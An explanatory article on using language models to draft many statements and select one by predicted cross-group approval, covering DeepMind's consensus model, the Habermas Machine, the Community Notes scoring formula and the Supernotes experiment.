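# Searching over AI-written statements for predicted approval across divides

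## How the method works: draft many statements, predict the votes, keep one

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write dozens of versions of a short text within seconds. Since 2022, researchers have used that speed to search for wording that people on opposite sides of a dispute will accept. One model writes the versions, a second model predicts how each reader would rate them, and a formula or voting rule picks one based on those predictions. Readers usually see only that version.

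The method has two main uses so far. One is the group statement, a text meant to express what all members of a discussion group can endorse. The other is the fact-checking note, a few sentences of context under a misleading post. Volunteers write and rate these notes on the social network X in a programme called Community Notes. Both uses aim for cross-group approval, meaning that people who usually disagree with each other approve of the same text. If seven readers in ten love a text and the other three loathe it, its average approval can be high even though the readers are still divided.

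### Five people and a tax on sugary drinks

Suppose five people disagree about a tax on sugary drinks. One wants it to protect children's teeth, and another thinks it would fall hardest on the poor. A third would accept it if the money went to the health service, a fourth opposes any new tax, and the fifth mostly dislikes being told what to drink. Each writes a paragraph in private. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) included this question in a set of nearly 3,000 for small groups in Britain, and describes a system that uses the four steps in a simple form.

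First, a language model reads the question and all the paragraphs and writes a candidate pool, the set of drafts from which the system will choose. Bakker and colleagues used 16 drafts. Ideally, the drafts differ in what they propose as well as in phrasing, because searching over paraphrases of the same position achieves very little. For example, one draft might support the tax with the revenue earmarked for health, another might reject it and recommend clearer labels, and another might say only that children's health matters.

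Second, a rater model, which predicts how a particular person would rate or rank a given text, scores every draft in the pool for each member of the group. It takes in the question, one person's paragraph and one draft, and returns a number for how likely that person is to agree with the draft. With sixteen drafts and five people, that makes eighty numbers. To train the model, Bakker and colleagues used ratings from earlier participants, who had each rated six drafts on a seven-point scale. They broke each person's six ratings into fifteen pairs, threw out the ties, and trained the model to pick the draft in each pair that the person had rated higher. They recruited new participants for every session, so the model's only information about our five people is what they have just written.

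Third, an aggregation rule (a formula or voting method that turns many ratings or rankings into one score or one winner) uses the eighty numbers to pick one statement. Applying the rule to predicted votes instead of real ones is called a simulated election, or a simulated jury if the imagined voters are rating a note.

Fourth, the system shows the winning draft to the five people, who can then vote for the first time on whether they agree with it.

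The pipeline can also run in a loop. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. After each simulated election, the members of a group rank a few of the machine's statements themselves. They criticise the top one in writing, and the machine then drafts and selects again with the criticisms as extra input.

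### Choosing among drafts, as distinct from training the writer

The system drafts, scores and selects statements when someone uses it, after training has ended, so engineers call this an inference-time method. In the basic version, called best-of-N, the system generates N drafts and keeps the one with the highest predicted score. The main alternative is reinforcement learning, which uses the same rater model's scores as a reward to adjust the writing model's weights over many rounds, until that model tends to produce high-scoring text on the first attempt.

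Bakker and colleagues chose the search partly because it let them change the aggregation rule at the time of use. An organiser who wants the most unhappy member of the group to count for more can change one line of the selection step, whereas a model trained to maximise average approval would need retraining. They also cited earlier work in which reranking a batch of drafts did at least as well as reinforcement learning. The search also keeps the rejected drafts and their predicted scores, which anyone with access can inspect.

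The method requires extra computation every time it is used, and each additional draft helps less than the one before. If the drafts' predicted scores follow a bell curve, the best of 16 will average about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean of the pool, and the best of 32 about 2.1, so doubling the work adds about 0.3 standard deviations. These gains are in *predicted* approval, and how much real readers' approval rises depends on the rater model.

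Researchers have usually also trained the model that writes the statements, so the distinction between search and training is a little blurred. Bakker and colleagues fine-tuned theirs (continued its training on a small, selected set of texts) on drafts with a mean quality rating of at least 6 out of 7. They chose not to filter those drafts by agreement, so that the pool would keep a variety of positions for the search to choose between.

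### One pool, three winners

The aggregation step can determine which statement is kept. Suppose group A makes up 60% of a population and group B 40%, and the rater model has predicted how much each group would approve of statements X, Y and Z.

| Statement | Group A (60%) | Group B (40%) | Weighted average | Minimum | Weighted geometric mean | Head-to-head majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
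| X | 0.95 | 0.30 | **0.69** | 0.30 | 0.60 | **beats Y and Z** |
| Y | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 | **0.60** | 0.63 | loses to both |
| Z | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.45 | **0.64** | beats Y only |

The utilitarian rule averages everyone's approval. For X that gives 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.69, and X wins. The egalitarian rule uses only the lowest approval, that of the least satisfied party, and Y wins. The Nash rule multiplies the approvals together. The geometric mean is the n-th root of the product of n approvals, so it always gives the same winner as the product. With the groups weighted by size, the score for Z is $0.80^{0.6} \times 0.45^{0.4} \approx 0.64$, just ahead of Y. The product is more sensitive to changes in low approvals, since a fall from 0.2 to 0.1 in one person's approval halves it, just as a fall from 0.8 to 0.4 in another's does.

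Bakker and colleagues treated these rules as settings of one formula from welfare economics, in which $u_i$ is the predicted approval of person $i$ and $\alpha$ measures aversion to inequality:

$$W_\alpha = \left(\frac{u_1^{p} + u_2^{p} + \dots + u_n^{p}}{n}\right)^{1/p}, \qquad p = 1 - \alpha$$

At $\alpha = 0$ this is the average. As $\alpha$ approaches 1 it becomes the geometric mean, and as $\alpha$ grows without limit it becomes the minimum. In the example, X wins while $\alpha$ is below about 0.47, Z wins from there to about 1.24, and Y wins at every higher value. The predictions don't determine which $\alpha$ to use. Somebody has to make a political choice about how much inequality of approval to tolerate.

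X wins under the weighted average only because the group that favors it is larger. If the two groups counted equally, all three statements would average 0.625. The Nash result depends on small differences in the predictions. If group B's predicted approval of Y rose from 0.60 to 0.62, Y would overtake Z. An error of two percentage points is small for any model that predicts people's opinions, so when the top drafts score this closely, noise in the rater model may determine which one wins.

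In a real pool, the same draft can easily rank first under several rules, particularly when the drafts are similar. When Bakker and colleagues compared the average, the Nash rule and the minimum on live groups, they found no reliable difference in either the group's average agreement or the agreement of its most dissenting member.

### Counting rankings instead of scores

Every rule so far assumes that a score of 0.8 from one person means the same as a 0.8 from another. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) call that assumption questionable and warn that participants may gain by overstating how strongly they feel if strength of feeling counts. The Habermas Machine therefore converts each person's predicted scores into a ranking, discards the scores, and combines the rankings using the Schulze method, a voting procedure that compares statements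 in pairs.

For every pair of statements, the method counts how many voters prefer one to the other. If one statement beats each of the others, it wins. In the example, group A is a majority and everyone in it ranks X first, so X beats both other statements by 60 to 40.

Majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose nine voters rank P, Q and R, and P beats Q by 6 to 3, Q beats R by 7 to 2, and R beats P by 5 to 4. The Schulze method resolves this by comparing chains of victories, where a chain is as strong as its weakest victory. The chain from P to R through Q has victories with 6 and 7 votes, so its strength is 6. The strongest chain from R back to P is the direct win, with a strength of 5, so P ranks ahead of R. P also ranks ahead of Q, by 6 to 5, and therefore wins.

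The method has a property that suits machine-written pools especially well, known as independence of clones: near-identical candidates do not split the vote. Imagine a plain first-choice vote on the three statements above, except that the language model has written X twice in slightly different words. Group A divides 30 to 30 between the copies, and Y wins with the 40% of group B. Language models repeat themselves a good deal, so a rule with this weakness would partly be measuring how often the writer happened to produce each idea. Under the Schulze method, one of the two versions of X still wins. (The average, the minimum and the Nash rule avoid the problem in another way, since each draft's score depends on that draft alone.)

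But rankings leave out how strongly each group approves of a statement, which matters when the group is divided. If group B's approval of X fell from 0.30 to 0.01, X would still be the Schulze winner, because B's ranking would not change. A majority count does not require the winner to appeal across a divide. If the winner does so in practice, the reason is either the pool of statements or that the group's members do not split into two fixed camps. Theorists have looked for rules that protect minorities more firmly, such as choosing from the proportional veto core, the set of statements that no coalition can block when a coalition's power to block grows with its size.

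### The scoring formula of Community Notes

Community Notes faced the problem of aggregating real ratings before anyone tried to predict them. The programme began in January 2021 as Birdwatch, when X was still Twitter. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) reports that the pilot displayed the notes with the most helpful ratings, and that contributors tended to rate along party lines. A note could therefore be displayed because it pleased the side with more raters.

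The replacement, which Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe, tries to explain each rating by the rater's viewpoint first and to credit the note only with what remains. Its prediction for the rating that user $u$ gives to note $n$, where 1 means helpful and 0 unhelpful, is

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

The predicted rating is the sum of the overall mean, the rater intercept (some people rate everything generously), the note intercept, and the product of the rater's factor and the note's factor. The factors are positions on a single line, which the algorithm infers from who rates alike, without being told who is on the left or the right. The product raises the predicted rating when the rater and note are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The note intercept, $i_n$, is the Community Notes helpfulness score, the part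 of a note's ratings that the raters' viewpoints do not explain. In the 2022 version, a note is shown to ordinary users if its score is at least 0.40 and marked as not helpful if its score is −0.08 or less. Notes with scores in between wait for more ratings.

The algorithm rewards approval across viewpoints because of how it fits these numbers. It looks for values that predict the observed ratings well, but it penalizes large values, and the penalty on intercepts (0.15) is five times the penalty on factors (0.03). It therefore attributes ratings to helpfulness mainly when viewpoint doesn't explain them well.

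Suppose the overall mean is 0.5, no rater is unusually generous or strict, and every rater is at either −1 or +1 on the line. If a note has ratings from both ends and all of them are helpful, no position on the line can explain them. The algorithm therefore has to accept the penalty for a high intercept, and the best fit is about 0.43, which is enough for the note to appear on X. If all the ratings are helpful but come only from raters at −1, a viewpoint factor explains nearly everything with a small penalty, so the intercept is about 0.08 and the note doesn't appear. If a note has helpful ratings from one end and an equal number of unhelpful ratings from the other, its intercept is zero.

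The intercept still differs from the minimum rule. It estimates roughly what a rater in the middle of the line would think, so strong approval on one side can make up for weak approval on the other. With the two groups at opposite ends of the line, the three statements from the table would get almost identical scores, since all three have the same midpoint of 0.625. The intercept corrects for the size of the groups but doesn't require the less happy group to approve.

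Wojcik and colleagues tested whether notes chosen in this way also work better for ordinary users who hadn't rated them. In a December 2021 survey, people who saw such notes were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw the post alone. The reduction was 22% for notes chosen by a simple baseline rule, which required at least 84% helpful ratings. Democrats found the formula's notes about three percentage points more helpful than the baseline notes, and Republicans about ten points. The researchers had used the same survey to pick their algorithm, which biases the result upward. In a new survey in April 2022, with a somewhat lower bar for including notes, the reduction was 26%. A partisan gap also remained, with nearly 80% of Democrats and close to half of Republicans calling the selected notes helpful.

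The formula matters for the search over drafts because it works with ratings from any source, including predictions. A system that can predict the ratings that many different contributors would give a note can use the formula to calculate a helpfulness score before anyone has read the note.

### Three systems and two questions

The main systems were published between 2022 and 2024. In 2022 Bakker and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind published their consensus model, which chose among 16 drafts by predicted agreement. In October 2024 a team at the same company, by then called Google DeepMind, published the Habermas Machine, which replaced averaged scores with predicted rankings combined by the Schulze method. Supernotes, also from 2024, applied the approach to Community Notes. A language model combines the notes that volunteers have proposed for a post into new drafts, and a simulated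 jury of contributors picks one.

A language model that has read five people's opinions may write an acceptable compromise on its first attempt, in which case the rater model and the election add computation but little benefit. To measure how much the search adds to a single good draft, an experiment needs to compare statements from the same model, given the same opinions, with and without the selection step. Comparing the full system with a human writer doesn't isolate the effect of the search, because the result also depends on how well the language model writes.

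The search may also select for qualities other than agreement. A rater model learns from people's ratings, and people may rate a statement highly because it is longer, more polished, or too vague to object to. Best-of-N will favor any of these qualities that raises the predicted score. Bakker and colleagues wrote that they did not know exactly why participants preferred the chosen statements. They also noted that these statements received more top marks for quality, so some of the apparent consensus may have been a liking for good prose.

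## Experiments with small discussion groups

DeepMind's researchers tested the method on live groups twice, for papers published in 2022 and 2024. Both times they included a version of the system that wrote only one draft, with no selection, which makes it possible to measure what the search adds.

For the first study, Bakker and colleagues recruited 3,211 people in Britain through a crowdsourcing site and put them into 746 groups of four or five. The writer model was Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The rater model started as a second copy of Chinchilla, with an extra layer at the end that outputs a single score.

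A session took up to an hour and covered four questions. For each question, participants first rated a "position statement", the question reworded as a claim, such as "We should lower the speed limit on roads." They then had five minutes to write their own opinion on a page that blocked pasting. After waiting up to two minutes while the system drafted and selected statements, they rated each one for agreement and writing quality on seven-point scales. Then they rated all the statements again in a new order. The researchers compared the two sets of ratings to catch people who were answering more or less at random, and dropped about three in ten participants because their ratings matched poorly.

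The researchers trained both models, collected new ratings on the drafts, and trained both models again. In total, the rater model learned from about 10,400 pairs of statements. Besides the ties, the researchers had removed every pair that a person had rated only one point apart, because the model trained faster and predicted better without them. So it learned from fairly clear preferences, whereas choosing among sixteen drafts by the same writer must often involve comparing drafts that a person would rate about the same.

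### One draft against sixteen

The main experiment compared four systems. The zero-shot system was plain Chinchilla with a short prompt about a citizens' jury reaching a consensus view. The few-shot system added three worked examples to that prompt. SFT-Base (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning) was Chinchilla after further training on statements that earlier participants had rated as well written, and it returned its first draft. SFT-Utilitarian differed from SFT-Base only in that it searched over sixteen drafts and returned the one with the highest predicted average agreement.

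Each system wrote two statements per question, and the participants rated them all in random order. The table covers the divisive rounds, in which at least one group member disagreed with the others about the position statement. About half of all rounds were divisive.

| System | Fine-tuned writer | Drafts per statement | Statements less divisive than the position statement | Rounds with a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with |
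|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | no | 1 | 54.6% | 33.8% |
| Few-shot | no | 1 | 53.1% | 31.6% |
| SFT-Base | yes | 1 | 58.8% | 31.9% |
| SFT-Utilitarian | yes | 16 | 65.6% | 40.8% |

With the search, groups that had started out divided reached unanimity in 40.8% of rounds, compared with 31.9% without it. Each figure has a margin of error of about five points, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger than nine points. SFT-Base, which used fine-tuning alone, did no better on unanimity than the plain prompted model.

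The results are different when the measure is how strongly people agreed. Bakker and colleagues fitted a regression to the ratings that allowed for some people being more generous than others and some questions being easier. The search raised the odds that a rating would land above any given point on the scale by about 13%, while fine-tuning, compared with the few-shot prompt, raised them by about 49% (the coefficients are 0.12 and 0.40, in log-odds). On topics that were not in the models' training data, the search raised the odds by about 30% and fine-tuning by about 42%. The difference between the two estimates for the search is within what chance could produce, so these results don't show that searching helps more on unfamiliar topics, where a single draft is more likely to go wrong.

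The search mattered less than the writer's training for average agreement, but it accounts for the whole improvement in unanimity. A better-written statement can move many people from "somewhat agree" to "agree" without persuading the one person who objects to its position. The search can switch to a draft with a different position, which is presumably what gets that person to agree.

The researchers also counted how often a group preferred one system's statements to another's, leaving out ties. SFT-Utilitarian beat both prompted models more than 70% of the time, and in a follow-up with 224 people it won 80% of comparisons with the few-shot system and 82% with the zero-shot one. Its win rate against SFT-Base, which writes a single draft without searching, was much lower. Bakker and colleagues describe it as similar to the full system's 59.4% win rate against a version with 1.4 billion parameters,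 which means that groups with a preference chose the SFT-Base draft about 40% of the time.

A win rate of 59% is hard to judge without knowing the highest rate possible. People's ratings are noisy, so even a perfect choice from the pool would sometimes lose. To find the maximum, the researchers would have needed participants to rate all sixteen drafts, so that they could compare the predicted winner with the real one. Participants rated only what the system returned. SFT-Base stands in well for a typical draft from the pool, but the quality of the best rejected draft is unknown.

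The small version, which had a 1.4-billion-parameter writer and a rater model of the same size, beat the prompted 70-billion-parameter models about three times in four. This suggests that training and selection together mattered more than a fiftyfold difference in size. But the small version was trained on data that the large model had helped to produce, so the result doesn't mean that a small team could have started with the small model.

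### What a winning statement looks like

One group of four discussed whether to ban smoking in the home. Three members were against a ban, two of them with a caveat about children, and the fourth wanted smoking banned everywhere. SFT-Base's statement supported a ban in homes where children are present, which looks like the natural compromise. One member agreed, two were neutral and one disagreed. The full system's statement supported a ban in public places but not in the home, which is private. Two members strongly agreed, one somewhat agreed, and the member who wanted a total ban somewhat disagreed.

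On the seven-point scale, the searched statement averaged 5.5 and the single draft 4, and the search also raised the lowest rating from 2 to 3. But the person on the other side of the argument still disagreed with the result, so it failed by the standard of cross-group approval. This is only one example, and everyone endorsed a statement in 40.8% of divisive rounds. In the rest, at least one person did not endorse anything the full system offered.

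Changing the aggregation rule did not help with this and made no reliable difference overall. In the only comparison by Bakker and colleagues that was distinguishable from chance, the least satisfied member rated statements chosen for their average rating higher than statements chosen to suit the least satisfied member. The researchers' explanation is that maximizing the average already raises the lowest ratings, so the rules have much the same effect.

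Prediction errors may be another reason. The minimum depends on a single prediction, the lowest of the four or five, and if that prediction is off, the system picks the wrong draft. An average partly cancels the errors. As long as the predictions are noisy, a rule designed to protect the unhappiest member could therefore protect them less well than a cruder rule. This matters for the argument that organizers can control fairness through the voting rule. In their 2026 paper on AI mediation, Tessler and colleagues call the aggregation step a transparent lever, which could for example amplify a minority's voice. The design does allow organizers to change the rule, but in the one experiment that tested such a change, it did not have the intended effect.

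### Leaving some members out

A statement could win high ratings without reflecting the group's opinions, because it is sensible and inoffensive. To check for this, Bakker and colleagues generated some statements from only three or four of a group's five opinions, without telling the participants. Everyone in the group rated these statements, including the people whose opinions had been left out.

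Those people agreed with the statements less than the others did, by 0.47 points on the seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73). They rated the writing quality about the same, with a difference of 0.10 that could easily be zero. Generic good prose would have pleased everyone equally, so the system was evidently using what people had written.

Leaving out a person's opinion lowered their rating by only half a point, which is half the distance between "somewhat agree" and "agree". Members of a group often share views, so a statement built from four opinions will cover much of the fifth, and part of any statement's appeal is probably generic. The test also doesn't show which component tailored the statements. The writer never received the missing opinions, so the drafts alone could account for the whole difference.

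The 2022 study also compared the system's statements with human writing. Participants preferred the system's statements to the other members' opinions 78% of the time on average, and preferred the best statement to the best opinion 65% of the time. But the members had written their opinions to argue for their own views and had not been asked to write something the group could share, so they and the system were doing different tasks.

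### The Habermas Machine

Tessler and colleagues set up a fairer contest two years later and rebuilt much of the system for it. The model that wrote the statements was still the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, now fine-tuned on data from 2,473 participants discussing 1,630 questions. They used a smaller rater model, with 1.4 billion parameters, and trained it on participants' rankings of several statements instead of the scores used in 2022. They fitted it with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula in which the probability that a person prefers one statement to another depends on the difference between the statements' scores for that person.

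As a side task during training, they also had the rater model predict whether people would rate a statement's quality as high or low. That may have made it better at judging text in general. But because one network was learning both tasks, its rankings may reflect how well a statement is written as well as agreement.

The published experiments used a pool of 16 drafts per run. Later descriptions sometimes give a larger pool because Tessler and colleagues mentioned 32 as an example in 2026.

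In the main experiments, the machine ran several times per question, so the group received several simulated winners. Members rated and ranked these finalists, and the same Schulze rule picked a winner from their real rankings. After the round of criticism, they did the same with the revised finalists, and then each member chose between the first winner and the revised one. The process took about fifteen minutes per question.

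Each final statement was selected twice, first by predicted votes and then by real ones. High approval for the final text is therefore weak evidence about how well the simulated election worked, because the group had rejected some of the machine's choices.

### Against human mediators

To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 439 participants in 75 groups of six. One randomly chosen member of each group became the mediator, and the other five wrote opinions. The researchers trained the mediators to write group statements and promised them a bonus each time the group preferred theirs. Over the session, bonuses could increase base pay by about half. Each group then saw one statement from its mediator and one from the machine, without a round of criticism.

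Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. They also rated the machine's statements as better written and endorsed them more strongly. The odds of a higher rating were 54% greater for quality and 36% greater for endorsement.

Part of this difference was due to length. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105, and longer statements did better on every measure. The researchers had tried to get the mediators to write more. After they adjusted for length, the machine's statements still scored higher on endorsement, which was measured by asking participants whether they personally agreed with the statement.

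A separate panel of 155 outsiders compared the two sets of texts. They found the machine's statements clearer, more informative, less illogical, and better at capturing the majority's view. They saw no reliable difference in whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority's view, the two criteria that matter most for a method meant to find text acceptable to both sides.

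The machine's lead of 56 to 44 over ordinary people with a little training is modest. Tessler and colleagues are careful to call the mediators nonprofessional, and they put more weight on speed and the prospect of working with larger groups than on beating them. The machine needed seconds, while the mediators needed several minutes.

Like any comparison with human writers, the contest doesn't isolate the effect of the search. To do that, the researchers could have collected several human drafts for each group and used the rater model to pick one.

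### How much the simulated election contributed

Tessler and colleagues used ablation to isolate the effects of two parts of the machine, the rater model and the fine-tuning of the writer. Ablation means removing one part of a system and measuring how much worse the system does. Three groups of participants, 1,692 people in all, completed 1,047 rounds of discussion. Some of the questions came from topics that the researchers had held out of training.

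Tessler and colleagues (2026) conclude that the simulated election, meaning the rater model and the voting rule together, was "most responsible" for the statements that groups endorsed highly. The sentence includes no number, so it ranks the components but doesn't show how large the gap between them is.

It is still the strongest claim for the search in either study, but it fits poorly with the 2022 results, where fine-tuning the writer raised average agreement more than the search did. By the later study, the rater model had learned from rankings, which ask people to compare statements directly, and the election had replaced the averaging of scores. The 2022 experiment also never tried the search on drafts from a model that was only prompted, so it measured the effect of fine-tuning without the search, but the effect of the search only after fine-tuning. If the two partly substitute for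 each other, whichever is added second will seem to contribute less.

Both experiments found that selecting among drafts helps, but their results differ on how much of the improvement came from selection. The 2022 study allows a firmer estimate because it reports the size of the effect. Groups preferred the selected draft to a single draft by roughly 59 to 41, and about nine more rounds in a hundred ended in unanimity. Selection may well have helped more in the 2024 system. Largely the same team at one company produced both papers, using the same family of language models, so they are closer to two versions of one experiment than to independent confirmation.

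The ablation doesn't show whether the Schulze method itself contributed, because removing the election removes both the predictions and the rule. Switching between rules made no visible difference in 2022, so the predictions probably account for most of the effect, but that is an inference from a system that averaged scores.

### Criticism and revision

The round of criticism produced a clearer gain. At the end, participants chose the revised statement over the first one 68%, 64% and 66% of the time in the three groups of participants. They may have favored the revision partly because they had put work into criticizing the first statement, or because they saw the revision last.

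Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment to address this, with 245 participants in 50 groups. Everyone wrote criticisms, but the machine used them for only some of the new statements. Participants ranked those statements higher than the others, and the difference remained after adjusting for length. So the content of the criticisms mattered, not just the experience of writing them.

Members' criticisms improve the statement by giving the machine new information about what a particular person could not accept in a particular sentence. A bigger pool also helps, but it adds no information about the members, because all sixteen drafts are based on the same five paragraphs. For an organizer with limited time, asking people what is wrong with a decent draft may be more useful than having the computer write another sixteen, although nobody in these experiments compared the two directly.

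### A representative sample

Most participants came from a crowdsourcing platform, whose users differ from the general public. To see whether this mattered, Tessler and colleagues worked with the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits for citizens' assemblies. It selected 200 people to match the British population by age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023 and discussed nine questions on topics including Brexit, immigration and the retirement age.

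These participants endorsed the group statements about as strongly as the crowdsourced participants had, and they too preferred the revised versions. In both kinds of sample, groups tended to be less divided afterwards. The assembly did not repeat the comparison with human mediators or test the machine without its simulated election, so the evidence on those two points comes only from the crowdsourced groups.

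It was also less than a full assembly, because members heard no experts and had no stage for gathering facts. The machine cannot check facts itself, so its statement may be misinformed if the members' opinions are.

### Beyond five people in Britain

No group in either study had more than five people writing opinions. In 2022 this was partly because the model's prompt could hold only a handful of paragraphs. Tessler and colleagues point out that Gemini 1.5, a later Google model, could fit a thousand opinions into a single prompt, but they did not test this. Unanimity, a reasonable hope among five people, would be close to impossible in a group that large, and a 126-word statement, which is long enough to cover five opinions, would have to leave out most of the thousand.

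The members also never talked to each other. They wrote in private and the machine read what they wrote. This spares people from being shouted down or shamed into agreement, but it also keeps them from asking each other questions, seeing each other's reactions or getting to know each other. The experiments compare machine mediation with human mediation that was also written and private, but not with a face-to-face discussion among five people.

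The researchers screened the topics, which were British policy questions. For the 2022 study, they excluded questions likely to provoke extremist or discriminatory remarks. This was sensible because strangers were being paid to write to each other, but it removed some of the conflicts in which a bridging statement would be most valuable. Many of the remaining questions were not very divisive for the groups that discussed them. In 2022, everyone started on the same side in about half of the rounds. The 2024 experiments had more initial disagreement, with at least some in 77% of rounds. The outcome had no consequences in either study, and someone may accept a vague sentence about taxes in an experiment but oppose it in a bill.

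It is also unclear what an endorsement means. Tessler and colleagues suggest that a member may endorse a statement as a fair account of the discussion's outcome, including any disagreements, without sharing all the views in it. Winning that kind of endorsement would still be an achievement, but it wouldn't show that the group agreed on what to do.

Chinchilla dates from 2022, and its single drafts were often poor. On one housing question, the zero-shot system's entire statement was a refusal to subsidize house prices, although four of the group's five members supported subsidies at least conditionally. Writing sixteen drafts and discarding fifteen can help such a system a lot. A better model's typical draft would be better, and if its drafts were also more alike, there would be less to choose from. But a better model might also find several different compromises that Chinchilla would have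 missed, which would make choosing among them matter more.

Tessler and colleagues found that their fine-tuned system predicted people's rankings better than a prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro. But neither study asked a group to choose between a statement selected by a search and a single statement written by a strong modern chat model.

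## An experiment with fact-checking notes

*Supernotes* (De, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI chat model, as its writer and gave it only a prompt, whereas the researchers in both DeepMind studies had trained the writer model for the job before they added the search. The system simulates votes by Community Notes volunteers, who have long public rating histories. Co-author Michiel Bakker had worked on both DeepMind systems, and co-author Jay Baxter works on Community Notes at X.

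### Why most notes never appear

X showed no note on 91% of the posts for which volunteers had proposed one, because none won enough support across viewpoints. Mohammadi and colleagues, who counted the programme's first four years, found a slightly higher success rate, with 13.55% of such posts ever receiving a note that reached "helpful" status. More proposed notes don't necessarily help. The post with the most notes in their data, Donald Trump's mugshot from August 2023, had 90, and X displayed none.

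De and colleagues suggest two reasons. Some notes are one-sided and appeal only to that side, and others contain only part of the relevant context. Their example is a post announcing that President Biden would cancel medical debt if re-elected. One volunteer wrote that a president has no authority to do this and cited the Supreme Court's ruling on student loans. A second wrote, more combatively, that Biden wasn't going to do it. A third pointed out that the administration planned to ban medical debt from credit reports. None of the three notes had received a verdict. The Supernote combined the first and third notes in two sentences, kept both their links and left out the second note.

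The third reason is a shortage of ratings, which better writing does little to fix. Mohammadi and colleagues found that 87.7% of all notes never left the "Needs More Ratings" category. Li and Bakker (2026) explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that the formula's penalty on high scores stays the same however few ratings a note has, so it is hard for a note with few ratings to overcome it. According to *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026), ratings per submitted note fell by 35% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. A Supernote submitted as one more note also needs ratings, so it can help with only part of the 91%.

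### A hundred drafts and a simulated jury

For each post, the system has GPT-4o-mini write 100 drafts. The prompts contain different subsets of the volunteers' notes in different orders, so the drafts differ in content as well as wording. The system uses only notes that call the post misleading and whose helpfulness raters have not yet settled. The prompts also include the tags raters attached to these notes, such as a complaint about biased language. The system instructs the model to write a note that maximizes consensus among people of diverse opinions, uses neutral language, adds no new facts and fits in 280 characters.

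So even an unselected draft is written to win cross-group approval. The rater model had also influenced the drafts before the search began, because the researchers compared several prompt templates and kept the one whose winning drafts got the highest predicted scores and broke the fewest rules.

The rater model is a ten-layer neural network that De and colleagues trained on public Community Notes ratings. Its input is a list of 1,026 numbers, of which 512 represent the text of the post, 512 represent the text of the note, and two represent the rater. The rater's two numbers are their intercept and factor from the Community Notes formula, which measure how generously they rate and where they stand on the viewpoint line. The model outputs a probability for each of the three possible ratings: helpful, somewhat helpful and not helpful.

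The DeepMind models take as input a paragraph written by each person, whereas this experiment represents each rater with two numbers. Two raters with the same numbers get the same prediction for every note, even if one is a doctor and the note is about vaccines. The jury can therefore represent the main divide on Community Notes, roughly left against right, but not a disagreement between people who usually rate alike.

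To score a draft, the system picks jurors at random from all Community Notes raters and draws a rating for each one according to the predicted probabilities. Using each juror's most likely rating instead would inflate the scores. Suppose the model gives every juror a 60% chance of rating a mediocre draft helpful. Every juror's most likely rating is then "helpful", and the formula gives this unanimous verdict a score of about 0.6. With random draws, about 60% of the jurors rate the draft helpful, and the score is lower. Random draws also add some noise, so two nearly identical drafts can get different scores by luck.

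The system then applies the Community Notes formula to the predicted ratings. It keeps the jurors' intercepts and factors fixed and finds the factor and intercept for each draft that best fit the ratings. The draft with the highest intercept becomes the Supernote.

The system also discards any draft that is longer than 280 characters, not counting links, that has a broken link, or that cites a link absent from the volunteers' notes. It uses a language model to reject drafts that aren't neutral or that contain speculation or opinion. Invalid links caused the most rejections, at 8%. Usually GPT-4o-mini had cut off the end of a real link, and occasionally it had made one up. The style checks rejected very few drafts, probably because the prompt already specified that style.

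No filter checks whether the linked page supports the sentence. In the medical debt example, a volunteer inferred that a ruling on student loans also settles the question for medical debt, and the Supernote repeats that inference.

### Supernotes against the best existing notes

For the main experiment, De and colleagues tried to imitate how X might use the system. They looked at each post one hour after it had received its third note, and skipped it if any note had already reached helpful status. For each remaining post, they took the note with the highest Community Notes score at that point and generated a Supernote from the same material. The final sample was 100 recent English-language posts, all under 280 characters and without video.

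They recruited 42 Americans through a crowdsourcing service, half of whom described themselves as left-leaning and half as right-leaning. For each of 12 posts, participants saw two unlabelled notes in random order, rated both, and chose the more helpful one. This produced 504 comparisons and 1,008 ratings, with about five people judging each post.

Participants chose the Supernote 75.2% of the time. With "not helpful" scored as 0, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "helpful" as 1, the Supernotes averaged 0.76 and the best existing notes averaged 0.58. When participants rated both notes helpful, they still chose the Supernote 68.9% of the time.

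These figures are averages over all participants, and De and colleagues don't give separate ones for the left and the right, so a note could score well by appealing strongly to one half of the sample. The Community Notes formula, which the researchers also ran on the participants' ratings, gives better evidence of cross-group approval. To place each participant on the viewpoint line, they had everyone rate ten more notes on American politics that had sharply divided contributors. The Supernotes averaged 0.32 and the existing notes 0.24, so the Supernotes had broader support, but their average was still below the 0.40 needed for display.

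Participants also judged the Supernotes clearer, less argumentative and more complete, with the largest differences in context and sources. The system can't find new sources, so the Supernotes' advantage there must come from choosing among the volunteers' links and combining several of them. This helps readers, but any competent summary of three notes would provide much of the same benefit.

### Supernotes against random drafts

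De and colleagues ran a second experiment to measure the effect of the search itself. For each of 40 posts, they paired the Supernote with a random draft from the same generator. Twenty participants, again split evenly between left and right, compared 20 pairs each and preferred the Supernote 61.5% of the time.

| Supernote compared with | Comparisons | Supernote preferred | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
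| Best existing note | 504 | 75.2% | 71–79% |
| Random draft, all pairs | 400 | 61.5% | 57–66% |
| Random draft from the same notes | about 110 | 59.1% | 50–68% |
| Random draft from different notes | about 290 | 62.4% | 57–68% |

(The counts in the last two rows are estimates, worked out from the percentages.)

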